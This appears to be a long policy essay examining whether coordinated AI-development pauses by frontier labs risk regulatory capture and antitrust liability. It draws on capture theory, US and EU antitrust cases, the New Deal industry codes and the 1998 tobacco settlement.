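Stigler also asked why industries so often seek rules instead of money. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and by the figures he used, the oil industry would have been just as well off with $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they carried grew enormously.

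He also expected rules to slow the growth of new firms. For example, a new savings and loan association was not allowed to attract depositors by paying more than the going local rate. A percentage limit on the growth of labs' computing power would have the same effect.

Frontier developers fit this account fairly well. They are few and rich, and those that signed the accord have promised to meet regularly. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. That request is broader than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to get an exemption into the defence bill.

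But the labs also face opponents who can organise. Stigler found that states were less likely to license an occupation if businesses employed many of its members, and he reasoned that businesses have a motive to oppose licensing. AI labs sell to businesses as well as individuals, and a bank that spends $50 million a year on AI has good reason to fight a slowdown. The subscribers who sued the labs could collect treble damages if they win, so lawyers have a reason to do the organising that subscribers would not do for $12. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield themselves from competition.

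Stigler admitted that the evidence for his general rule was thin. In his study of when states began licensing 11 occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays edited by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Cary Coglianese points out that the United States abolished much of its regulation of airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to explain if incumbents control the rules that protect them. Sam Peltzman adds in the same collection that industries have often fought new regulation and gained influence over it only after losing that fight.

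### What a government would hold back

Even a government that wants to please an industry has reason not to give it everything. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, modelled a regulator who wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from the regulation. A voter who gains supports the regulator with probability f, which rises with the size of the gain. A voter who bears the burden opposes the regulator with probability h, which rises with the size of the burden. The regulator does best by raising the burden until a further increase would lose as many votes as it wins.

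Suppose a town council sets the price of bread for the three bakeries. If demand falls with price at the same rate as in the earlier example, raising the price from $4 to $4.50 adds $338 a day to the bakers' profit and costs their customers $431. Raising it from $6 to $6.50, the price that earns the bakers the most, adds only $38 and costs customers $281. A council that needs the customers' votes will stop before $6.50. Peltzman concluded that a cartel earns its members less if the government runs it than if they could run it themselves.

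The labs might accept that bargain, because they cannot bind the fifth lab themselves. If the government bound all five but demanded concessions that cost each of them 2, such as a promise not to raise prices, each would earn 8, which is still more than the 6.7 that the original four each earn while the fifth races.

A regulator can also gain votes by favouring some firms over others in the same industry. Stigler found that under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Small refiners had more influence in Washington than in the market. A limit on AI development that Congress wrote might likewise burden small developers less than one the leading labs wrote for themselves.

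### Campaigners, companies and the form of a rule

Companies can get a rule they like without inventing a public danger. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors. The Baptists' cause gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also makes the bootleggers money.

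Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

AI researchers who fear a catastrophe are like the Baptists, and a company that wants fewer competitors is like the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because that company can also employ those researchers, and the same executive can have both motives. The comparison also leaves open whether the danger is real. A Sunday closing law may save lives if Sunday drinking causes fatal accidents, no matter how much bootleggers earn from the law.

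The form of a rule may reveal more than a list of its supporters. Baptists and bootleggers both support closing the bars, but they would disagree about arresting the bootleggers. A government could similarly propose that incumbents pay for small developers' audits. In the entry example, the challenger would then enter but would still have to pass the audit. An incumbent that cared only about safety would have no reason to object, while one that wanted protection from competition would object strongly. This would be a rough test, because a company might object simply to avoid paying.

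Regulators can also choose rules that favour incumbents even when nobody lobbies for them. Yandle argued that regulators like simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce, leave fewer decisions to get wrong and look fair. For instance, regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions from every smokestack by the same percentage, although a single target for each plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. Limiting the growth of every lab's computing power to the same percentage would appeal to regulators for the same reasons, even if no lab had asked for it.

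### When the companies write the thresholds

A pause agreement needs a threshold for deciding which developers must stop. If the threshold depends on a test of dangerous capabilities, a small developer with a weak model can carry on. If it depends on, say, two years of safety records, a new developer must stop however harmless its model is. Incumbents that write the threshold know which requirements they already meet. They could choose those requirements to exclude challengers, or just because those are the ones they know best and trust.

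When a government agency writes the rules, an industry has to share its influence over them. Stigler observed that official procedures cause costly delays and that powerful outsiders force their way into the industry's discussions. In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Coglianese describes how lawyers have since tried to strengthen these procedural protections by requiring openness, limiting private meetings with officials and having courts examine an agency's reasons closely. Labs that settle a threshold among themselves avoid most of these constraints. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that industry does not need to capture regulations it created.

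Labs that write their own rules can't impose them on outsiders as a government can, and they risk lawsuits under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A lab that wanted to exclude challengers would do best to write the threshold with its rivals under an antitrust exemption and then have the government impose it on everyone. The White House accord provides only a small part of this arrangement, because it doesn't require other developers to follow the standards its signatories work out.

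Companies could also abuse a threshold by making it too weak. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the term corrosive capture for cases in which an industry gets a protective rule weakened. If the companies chose a test that no model would ever fail, they would never have to pause, and they could cite their agreement whenever Congress considered a stricter law. The agreement would not hurt challengers or subscribers in the market, but it would not make anyone safer.

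### What would prove capture

It is much easier to suspect capture than to prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To establish it, they say, an investigator should do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
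2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

By this standard, showing that the companies benefit proves very little. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for a beneficiary will find one. Carpenter and Moss note that an industry's gain may be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

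Incumbents can gain even from a neutral rule. Carpenter showed this in a 2004 mathematical model of a regulator that learns about firms from their records. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an auditor believes that 40 percent of developers are careless. A careful developer's model always passes the auditor's test, while a careless developer's passes half the time. The chance that a developer is careless is still 25 percent for a newcomer with one pass, but only 2 percent for an incumbent with five. An auditor that requires a chance below 5 percent will let the incumbent proceed and hold the newcomer back, although it treats evidence about both the same way and nobody has lobbied it. Carpenter and his colleagues later found that a model of this kind fits the Food and Drug Administration's behaviour far better than Stigler's theory does.

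An incriminating document would not be enough to prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, because he expected the commission to become useful to the railroads. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney predicted, not what the commission did. If a lab's executive wrote that a pause would put smaller competitors out of business, that would be evidence of motive, but an investigator would still have to show that the lab had changed the pause's terms.

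For a pause agreement, the public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, suggests defining it by the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, but no US statute yet sets out when frontier developers should pause. Independent evaluators could instead publish a threshold for pausing, and the danger it is meant to prevent, before negotiations begin. Critics could then dispute the threshold, and investigators could compare it with the agreement's final terms.

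Suppose the evaluators proposed letting any developer resume work after passing a safety test, but the final agreement also capped every developer's growth at 10 percent a year. The cap would shift the agreement toward the leader's interest unless someone could give a safety reason for it. Drafts, emails or testimony might then show that the leading lab asked for the cap, knew it did little for safety and got it over the evaluators' objections. Together, these facts would come close to meeting the standard.

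Sometimes the terms of a rule are strong evidence that it protects incumbents from rivals. Stigler describes how Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road whether or not it competes with a railroad. A pause agreement would be equally suspicious if it were stricter with developers that compete for the incumbents' customers than with equally dangerous developers that do not.

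So far, the public record contains only part of such a case. The companies have deliberately asked for an exemption, but there is no binding pause whose terms anyone could compare with the public interest, so accusing them of capture now is a prediction.

Carpenter and Moss think false diagnoses of capture are more common than missed ones, so they accept that their standard may miss some real cases. Their standard is sensible for judging an existing rule. But a government deciding whether to grant an exemption has to act before such proof is possible, so it can reasonably guard against capture on weaker evidence.

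Even proven capture would not always justify ending a pause. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing it. In the earlier example, a slowdown that lowered the danger by 2 points left the public 40 better off. If the labs added terms that kept challengers out and reduced that benefit by 25, the public would still be 15 better off, and the remedy would be to remove those terms and keep the slowdown. If the added terms reduced the benefit by 60 and nobody could remove them, the public would be 20 worse off than with no agreement.

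## Court cases in which safety was the defence

No court has yet ruled on an agreement to slow AI. The nearest precedents involve carmakers, engineers, dentists, and makers of boiler parts and electrical pipe. Most of these groups restricted competition in the name of safety or public health, and most lost or settled.

### Carmakers that slowed their own technology

By the 1950s, car exhaust was filling Los Angeles with smog. Time reported in 1969 that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to clean the exhaust. From 1955 the companies cross-licensed their pollution-control patents, so each could use what the others invented. This looks like the safety cooperation that AI labs want, but it also meant that a carmaker gained little by inventing a device first.

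In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for "hindering and delaying" pollution-control devices since 1953. According to the complaint, the companies had agreed that none of them would fit a new device before the others, and had jointly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices made by outside firms, and under state law that approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then produced their own devices in time for 1966. The outside firms, like the fifth lab in the earlier example, had never joined the slowdown, and their devices ended it.

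The companies settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the 1969 court opinion reproduced by vLex. They admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarises the settlement as prohibiting them from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to take a joint position before regulators on safety and emission standards. AI companies that meet regularly could face a similar accusation if they jointly told a government that a stricter safety test was impossible.

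Because the companies settled, no court decided whether their agreement had delayed cleaner cars, or by how long. Private plaintiffs sued afterwards, but they conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

In 2021, the European Commission formally found that German carmakers had run a cartel. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings from June 2009 to October 2014. They discussed a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. All three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes and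 on how far a car should travel between refills, so none had to worry that another would sell a cleaner car.

Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations*. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel, and the law firm Kramer Levin notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent. It also told the companies which parts of their joint work raised no concerns. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* lists standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing a software platform for dosing it.

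At least in Europe, companies can form a cartel just by agreeing not to improve a product, without fixing prices or selling fewer cars. A defender of a pause could fairly answer that competition would have protected people by making diesel exhaust cleaner, but may be making AI more dangerous, perhaps even deadly. That is a good reason to think a pause could help the public even though the diesel agreement hurt it. The argument is weaker as a legal defence, because in both cases customers get a worse product than competition would have given them.

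The diesel case applies more directly to the safety standards that the White House accord's signatories have promised to work out together. Suppose they agree that each lab will test a new model for two weeks. That standard is a minimum if labs may still test for longer. But if they also agree that no lab will test for longer or advertise longer testing, they have done what the carmakers did with AdBlue.

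### Engineers and dentists who called competition dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code banned members from bidding against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation and experience, and only then discuss the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could try another engineer, but could never compare competing bids. The Society argued that engineers who had to be the cheapest would cut corners, and that people would die in badly designed buildings.

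In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for customers, and a defendant could not defend itself by arguing that its industry was an exception. The Court pointed out that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute. Engineers who thought competition too dangerous for their profession could take that argument to Congress.

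The trial judge made no finding on whether the bidding ban prevented accidents, and the Supreme Court did not need one. Suppose the ban cost clients $50 million a year and prevented $80 million in deaths and damage. The Court would still have struck it down, even though the public would have been $30 million better off with it. Likewise, a ruling that a pause agreement was illegal would not show whether the pause did more harm than good.

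Felstead thinks the engineers' case is a serious obstacle for AI labs even if a court applies the rule of reason. The labs would mainly argue that racing is dangerous, and he doubts judges would listen to a claim that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

Eight years later, some dentists made a similar claim about X-rays. Insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays before paying, so they could refuse to pay for unnecessary treatment. The Indiana Federation of Dentists, which had fewer than 100 members, told its members not to send any. It said nobody could judge a patient's needs from X-rays alone, and that insurers who tried would deny people care.

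In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but ruled unanimously against the dentists. They had agreed to withhold something that customers wanted, and the Court found this harmful without requiring an elaborate market study. It repeated that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that customers would make dangerous choices without it. It added that the dentists had no good evidence of harm to patients.

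Labs defending a pause agreement could have better evidence than the dentists had. For example, an outside evaluator might have published a test in which a model helped a novice design a pathogen, so a court would not have to rely on the labs' own claims of danger. But the Court's first objection would still apply, because even with good evidence the labs would be arguing that customers should not get what competition would offer them.

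### Safety standards turned against a rival

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that most US states have adopted. A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of these devices. In 1971 a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

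A vice president of McDonnell & Miller helped run the heating boiler committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman planned a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay met its code. The chairman then drafted the reply, which went out on the Society's stationery and suggested that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the Society liable because it had let volunteers who worked for interested companies act in its name, even though it was a non-profit that had gained nothing from the scheme and had not approved it.

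Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in a building, faced competition from plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on approving plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. The steel companies said that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 new members to the Association solely to vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Organisers used walkie-talkies to tell them where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

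In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict that held the largest steel conduit maker liable and awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million before trebling. The jury had found that Allied Tube broke none of the standard-setting association's rules and acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Companies may generally ask a legislature for a law that hurts their competitors, because antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning their government. The Court refused to extend that protection to lobbying a private association whose members had a financial interest in the outcome.

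A mutual auditor would be open to both kinds of abuse. It would need technical experts, and many of the best ones work for the incumbents. Suppose developers must stop work on "similar" models, and a committee with four members from leading labs decides that a challenger's new model is similar. The challenger could sue the labs, and after *Hydrolevel* it could probably sue the auditor too. The risk of a suit gives an auditor a strong reason to keep lab employees off its committees. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Hydrolevel* 11 years after the boiler letter went out in 1971, and a challenger with little cash might go out of business long before it won.

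Allied Tube was held liable even though its safety concerns were sincere. This may be the most useful part of the case for judging AI companies, because a lab could honestly believe that a challenger's model was dangerous and still break the law by rigging a vote on it.

### Safety rules that courts have accepted

Most safety standards never lead to a lawsuit, and courts have upheld many of those that did. Gregory Neeld, a hockey player who had lost an eye in a game, sued the National Hockey League over its rule barring players with sight in only one eye. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld the rule. It found that the rule's main purpose and direct effect were to promote safety, and that any effect on competition was minimal.

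In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), another appeals court rejected a claim by a manufacturer of oil-well pump rods. The Institute had been slow to certify the company's new rod, but buyers could still purchase it without a certificate. An AI evaluator that only published its test results would be in a similar position, unlike an auditor whose verdict obliged labs to withdraw a model, because customers could then no longer decide for themselves.

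The Justice Department's second well-known investigation of carmakers over emissions also ended differently from the first. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to cut greenhouse gas emissions from new cars by more than the Trump administration planned to require. The department opened an inquiry into whether they had broken antitrust law, and closed it in February 2020 without bringing charges. John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that its political leadership had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

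A closed inquiry sets no precedent, but the carmakers had a plausible defence. Each could say it had made its promise to a state government, not to its competitors. They had also promised to make cleaner cars, which is nearly the opposite of what was alleged in 1969. Labs that each promised a government that they would run certain tests could use both arguments. If they instead promised to build more slowly, they could use only the first, and a plaintiff would want to know what they had said to each other beforehand.

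These cases can't be used to estimate how often safety agreements are a cover for something else, because the agreements people sue over aren't typical. Suppose companies adopt 1,000 safety standards, of which 20 are rigged against a rival. If half of the rigged standards and 1 in 100 of the honest ones lead to lawsuits, there will be about 10 lawsuits of each kind. Someone who read only the court reports would think that half of all safety standards were rigged, when the true figure is 2 percent. Court cases can also make rigged agreements seem rarer than they are, since secret agreements may never reach court. The Commission learned of the diesel cartel from one of the cartel's members.

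### Which pauses would be in most danger

Felstead ranks the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme by how firmly competitors would bind each other. For the safest end of the ranking, he relies on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat similar behaviour as an agreement. The last column pairs each version with the case it most resembles.

| Version of the pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk | Most similar case |
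|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement | *Twombly* |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable risk that the per se rule applies | The 2021 diesel decision |
| Each developer signs with a mutual auditor | More defensible, but one lab's failed test still stops the others | *Hydrolevel* |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | No violation by companies that obey it | California's emissions deal, though that was voluntary |

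The third version is the hardest to classify. Felstead suggests exploring whether a mutual auditor could count as a standard-setting organisation, since federal law already applies the rule of reason to such organisations when they develop standards. This would help the auditor more than the labs, because the law's definition excludes the companies that take part. The law would also have to be read broadly to cover an auditor that orders companies to stop work, which goes well beyond writing a standard.

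The per se rule could also apply to a pause because of its specific terms. Felstead gives the example of two labs that avoid duplicating work by having one serve businesses and the other consumers. That would divide the market, which is as clearly illegal as fixing prices. A pause that allowed each lab to continue only in its strongest field would come close to this. Labs that test each other's unreleased models might also work out when a competitor plans to release them, which would make it easier to coordinate without an agreement.

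According to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offence in a criminal case under Section 1, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone acted on it. Labs that agreed to slow down at a certain trigger might therefore face legal risk even if no model ever set it off and no lab slowed down.

### Whether the size of the danger should matter

Felstead also gives the best argument for treating AI differently, which is that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the lab that caused it. He thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

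The argument has a sound economic basis. A client who wants a safe building has a reason to pay more for a careful engineer, so competition can reward care. But a subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has almost no reason to pay $25 to slightly reduce the risk to everyone else, so competition rewards the careless lab.

But the engineers could have made much the same argument. A collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer, and their Society cited the safety of the public as well as of its clients. The Court rejected the defence anyway. To rule for the labs, a judge would have to say that their case is different because the possible harm is so large, and nothing in the engineers' case indicates how large it would have to be. The judge would also have to decide how likely the catastrophe was, and experts' estimates of that differ enormously.

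The labs' lawyers could find some help in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them, so they would not bid against each other for the most talented. MIT argued that this left more money for students who needed it. A federal appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had not looked hard enough at such benefits, and the Justice Department then settled. But the appeals court was partly persuaded that the agreement widened students' choice, which is a benefit to competition. The labs would need a similar argument, perhaps that a disaster at one lab would destroy the market for all of them, so a short pause protects competition in the long run.

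A court might accept that for a pause of a few weeks after a published test failure. It would be much harder to accept for an open-ended limit on the rate of progress, where no particular failure explains why customers have to wait. Felstead points out that even a good argument might come too late to be useful. A lab's chief lawyer has to decide whether to risk years of litigation, and can avoid that risk by advising the company not to sign.

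### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent every paying US subscriber to those services. As Huamani reports, they allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly through the public replies to Amodei on 12 September. They also say the agreement began to form in July, with the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

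The plaintiffs claim that subscribers are harmed if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition, because they pay the same money for a worse product.

The plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which the companies replace each lab's own responsibility with a collective limit. They don't object to a lab slowing down by its own decision, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, has said that AI could kill everyone if the most powerful technology companies control its safety through private agreements. He and Amodei agree about the danger, at least in public, but disagree about who should be allowed to deal with it.

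Their hardest task will be proving an agreement. The plaintiffs in *Twombly* were also subscribers, to telephone and internet services. They accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, and cited a chief executive who had told a newspaper that competing there might make quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw out the case before the subscribers could demand internal documents. Each company had its own good reasons to stay in its territory, so the complaint needed facts that pointed to an actual agreement, which it lacked.

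A case about airline baggage fees came closer to the public exchange between the AI companies. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow than lead. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009, and the judge let the case proceed, which gave the passengers access to the airlines' documents. But the fact that both airlines had charged the fee was not enough to take the case to trial. The airlines won in 2017, and an appeals court agreed the next year.

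The subscribers' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names at the top, asking them to stop supplying films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents for an evening ticket. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, even without proof that they had discussed it with one another. Each knew that the others had received the same invitation, and each took part. Amodei's essay was also an invitation that every competitor could see, and three of them publicly accepted it within a day.

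But the distributors did what the letter asked. The AI companies' replies set no pace or date, and when the subscribers sued, no slowdown could yet have made a subscription noticeably worse. Endorsing a goal is also different from promising a competitor to pursue it. To recover damages, the subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth. To have a court forbid the agreement, they would need to show only a threatened loss, but they would still have to show that an agreement existed.

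Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than anything the chief executives posted, because it points to private conversations. The case would be much stronger if documents showed that those conversations covered release dates or how much computing power each company would use.

The suit is less than three months old, and cases like it often take years. The first test is usually a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether those claims plausibly show an agreement. If the plaintiffs had only the public statements, the companies would have the stronger argument.

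The labs' position would weaken if they all slowed down at about the same time. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when companies do something that would make no sense for any of them alone. The July statement describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and Anthropic has argued that a lab that paused alone would achieve little. If several labs then paused together, the subscribers could quote both as evidence that each lab had known the others would pause too.

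## What happened when governments approved restraint among competitors

Labs that slow down together would face fewer lawsuits if the government approved the slowdown first. US governments have approved or imposed restraint among competitors before, with mixed results. Four well-known cases were meant to end the Great Depression, reduce smoking, protect the ozone layer and supply hospitals during a pandemic, respectively.

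### The industry codes of 1933–35

President Franklin Roosevelt believed that excessive competition had deepened the Depression by pushing down prices and wages. In June 1933, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted a "code of fair competition". In return, the industries had to raise wages and accept collective bargaining. By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming, according to *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004).

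The industries largely wrote the codes themselves. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, note that more than 700 applications reached the government in the first six weeks, so officials could not review every clause. The most common clause, which appeared in more than 400 codes, required firms to file their prices and give notice of any change. A firm that planned a price cut therefore had to warn its rivals, who could match the cut or talk the firm out of it. Many codes also set minimum prices. The steel code barred members from building new blast furnaces, and the ice code barred ice companies from luring away each other's employees.

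Cole and Ohanian found that wholesale prices of manufactured goods and fuels rose by an average of about 23 percent relative to the price of consumer services between February 1933 and May 1935. Some of that may have been recovery from the very low prices of early 1933, but the codes may also have contributed. The relative price of soft coal, whose producers agreed on a code with their miners, rose 17 percent, while that of hard coal, whose producers and miners failed to agree on one, fell 19 percent. The two fuels had somewhat different customers, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

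The codes also reduced production. Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, studied 66 industries and found that output grew significantly more slowly while their codes were in force. The industries that cut output most had codes that limited new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board.

A pause agreement could easily contain all three: a ban on new training runs, a cap on each lab's growth and regular reports to a shared auditor. Customers would probably feel the effect more slowly than in steel, since labs that stop training can still serve their existing models. But Taylor's finding is a good reason to care about who sees the labs' reports. An auditor can check a lab's computing power without passing the figures on to the lab's competitors.

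Cole and Ohanian's best-known estimate is that New Deal policies on competition and labour explain about 60 percent of the gap between actual US output and its long-run trend in the later 1930s. The figure comes from a model in which firms may collude only if they pay wages above the market rate, and it includes the effects of union laws that outlived the codes. A brief from the Levy Economics Institute objects that cartels were common long before 1933, that many would have survived without the codes, and that companies widely ignored the labour rules. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of what would happen under a pause agreement, which would not force up wages across most of the economy.

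Small firms complained that the codes favoured large ones. As Hannon (2010) explains in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*, many small manufacturers could compete only by charging less, and minimum prices took that advantage away. In April 1934, a New Jersey court fined a tailor named Jacob Maged $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail, of which he served three, because he had charged 35 cents to press a suit when the code required 40.

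Roosevelt appointed a board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow to investigate such complaints. It reviewed 3,375 of them, examined 34 codes and concluded that the codes promoted monopoly and hurt small businesses. One member, John Sinclair, refused to sign the first report because he thought the board had heard mostly one side. His objection was reasonable, since a board that invites complaints will hear little from contented firms. But the small firms' main complaint, about minimum prices, doesn't depend on the board's count, because a minimum price hurts firms that attract customers only by charging less.

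The codes were hard to enforce, even though a violation could bring a fine of $500 a day and six months in prison. Violators could also lose the right to display the Blue Eagle, an emblem the government asked shoppers to look for. In Taylor and Klein's sample of eight newspapers, the share of advertisements that carried the emblem fell from a peak of 44 percent in autumn 1933 to about 5 percent in early 1935. Officials processed 155,102 complaints, but only 564 cases reached the courts. Taylor and Klein argue that firms complied at first because they expected punishment, then saw others cheat without being punished and did the same.

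An antitrust exemption would therefore not be enough to make labs keep a promise to slow down, because someone would also have to punish the first lab that broke it.

In May 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the act, but some of the coordination continued. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes complained that he had received identical bids from steel companies 257 times between June 1935 and May 1936. Cole and Ohanian point out that the companies were still using a pricing system they had adopted under their code. Labs that spent a two-year exemption learning one another's costs and plans would still have that knowledge when the exemption expired.

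### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In the 1990s, US states sued the cigarette companies to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the companies settled with the other 46, promising them $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on marketing, including bans on cartoon characters and outdoor advertising. The stated aims were to recover medical costs and reduce smoking, especially among young people.

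*Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) describes how tobacco companies and a small group of state attorneys general negotiated the terms of their settlement in secret. Neither smokers nor companies that might later enter the market had a representative.

The way the companies paid mattered more for competition than the amount. The settlement tied most payments to current cigarette sales. Together with the four separate deals, it cost manufacturers about 40 cents for each pack they sold. Because all the major companies faced the same charge, each could raise its price without fearing that the others would keep theirs low. A fixed sum for past misconduct would have given a company little reason to raise its price, because it would have owed the same amount however many packs it sold.

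*The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) had criticised a national deal, similar to the 1998 settlement, that failed in Congress. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that it would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in profit and brought governments about $13 billion, with smokers paying most of the difference. They thought it would have helped the companies collude to raise prices, and that the 1998 settlement was equally bad. They also thought the limits on marketing to young people would cost shareholders little, because competition for new smokers used up most of the profit those smokers brought. After the first day of the 1997 talks, the companies had offered to give up Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man.

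Prices then rose by more than the payments seem to explain. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the settlement, cites a newspaper's figure that wholesale list prices, excluding taxes, rose nearly 80 percent. Manufacturers took in about 87 cents a pack in 1997, so that would be an increase of roughly 70 cents, while the payments were 40 cents. The actual increase was smaller because the companies also spent heavily on discounts.

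*Public Policy and Market Competition*, an economic study of cigarette prices after the settlement, could not reject the hypothesis that the companies were colluding. This is weaker than finding that they did. The test also assumes that the companies had perfect foresight and that each extra pack cost the same to make.

High prices normally attract new firms, and a newcomer that did not have to pay 40 cents a pack could have undercut the incumbents. The settlement therefore pressed states to pass laws requiring outside manufacturers to put about the same amount per pack in escrow, where it would be available if a state later sued them. The manufacturers might get the money back after 25 years. A company founded in 1999 had to make deposits even though it could not have caused any of the illnesses behind the lawsuits.

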